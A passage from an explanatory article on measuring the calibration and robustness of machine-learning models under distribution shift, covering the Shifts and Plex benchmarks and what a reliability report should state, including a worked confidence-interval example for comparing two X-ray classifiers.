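Averaging five dropout predictions made the U-Net less accurate but improved its R-AUC, and the same happened on 74 scans from Lausanne. The averaging may not explain all of the improvement, because the team also used a different measure of uncertainty for ensembles than for single models. The UNETR ensemble had the best accuracy and the best R-AUC, so choosing among these models doesn't require trading one for the other.

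The team also points out that Shifts doesn't test whether people can use a model's uncertainty estimates. For example, it is unclear how to show a doctor the uncertainty at every point in a brain scan without distracting them.

### A broader benchmark

*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a project led by Google researchers, tests a wider range of abilities and divides reliability into three areas. Uncertainty covers calibration, selective prediction, detecting unrelated data, and matching the spread of human labels. Robust generalization covers performance on familiar data, under covariate shift and on subpopulations. Adaptation covers learning from a few labelled examples and choosing which examples to label next. The tests span 10 types of task and 40 data sets. A model should do well in all three areas without being specially adjusted for each task, since earlier methods had often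 improved one ability at the expense of others.

Tran and colleagues summarise the results in a reliability score, a normalised average of 139 measurements for image models and 54 for language models. Averaging so many measurements can easily hide a problem with calibration. Across their image models, the overall score had a correlation of −0.98 with the training loss on a very large photograph collection, negative because a lower loss means a better fit. The correlation was −0.97 for the robustness part alone, but only −0.76 for the uncertainty part. Individual measures were generally strongly linked to pretraining performance, except for calibration error and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. A high overall score is therefore much stronger evidence that a model fits its training data well than that its confidence is correct.

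The researchers also built their own models, which combine large pretrained networks with a modified last layer and a form of ensemble that needs little compute. These two changes cut the networks' ECE by about half on familiar images and by about 3 points on shifted ones. Reliability tended to be lower on satellite pictures and tissue slides, which look least like the photographs used for pretraining. Pretraining on satellite images may not be enough to fix this, given how overconfident the satellite encoders in Lehmann et al. (2026) became on cloudy images.

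### What a report should state

A result on both requirements is useful only if readers can tell what it applies to. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* asks that any claim about reliability include a definition of failure, the operating conditions, and evidence for the exact configuration in use. Anyone who changes the model, the prompt or a tool should document the change and retest the parts it affects. Princeton University's audit of its agent tests found that a missing software import in one test set-up had made an agent fail every task that involved an Excel file, so those failures did not reflect the model's abilities.

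A report should first name both data sets and give the number of labelled cases in each and the source of the labels. Label errors can affect predictability as well as accuracy. When the Princeton team used only tasks without grading errors, predictability improved for almost every agent. The report should then describe the shift, such as a new scanner or a given severity of blur, and state whether prevalence or the definition of the classes also changed. Results from several shifts are more informative than results from one, because a model can do well on any fixed test set by chance.

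Readers also need to know whether the model was recalibrated, and if so, by which method and on which data. The recalibration data must be separate from the test data, which is easy to get wrong when the test set contains altered copies of the recalibration images. Minderer and colleagues fitted temperatures on 20% of the ImageNet validation photographs and left out the corrupted versions of those photographs when they tested on ImageNet-C. It is best to report accuracy and calibration both before and after recalibration, on familiar and on shifted data.

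A report needs to define each metric it names, because "robustness of 0.9" could be a ratio or an accuracy, and ECE depends on the number and type of bins. Accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and AUROC cover most of what a reader needs. If the report also gives the accuracy and number of cases at each level of confidence, readers can evaluate the model according to how much different errors matter to them.

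Finally, every estimate needs an interval, and a comparison between two models needs an interval for the difference. Suppose one model gets 800 out of 1,000 X-rays right and another gets 780. If exactly one model is right on 60 of the X-rays (the first on 40, the second on 20), the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.5 to 3.5 points. If that number is 300 (160 and 140), the interval is about −1.4 to 5.4 points, and the second model could be the better one. Readers can't calculate the interval from the two accuracies alone, because they are the same in both cases. If the developers trained each model several times, they should also report how much the results varied between runs.

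For model A, the hospital could report that it tested the model without recalibration on 1,000 X-rays from the new scanner, with diagnoses from two radiologists. Accuracy was 80% (95% interval 77.5% to 82.5%) and mean confidence was 95%, so the model was overconfident by 15 percentage points (12.5 to 17.5). Its AUROC was 0.5, because it gave every answer the same confidence.
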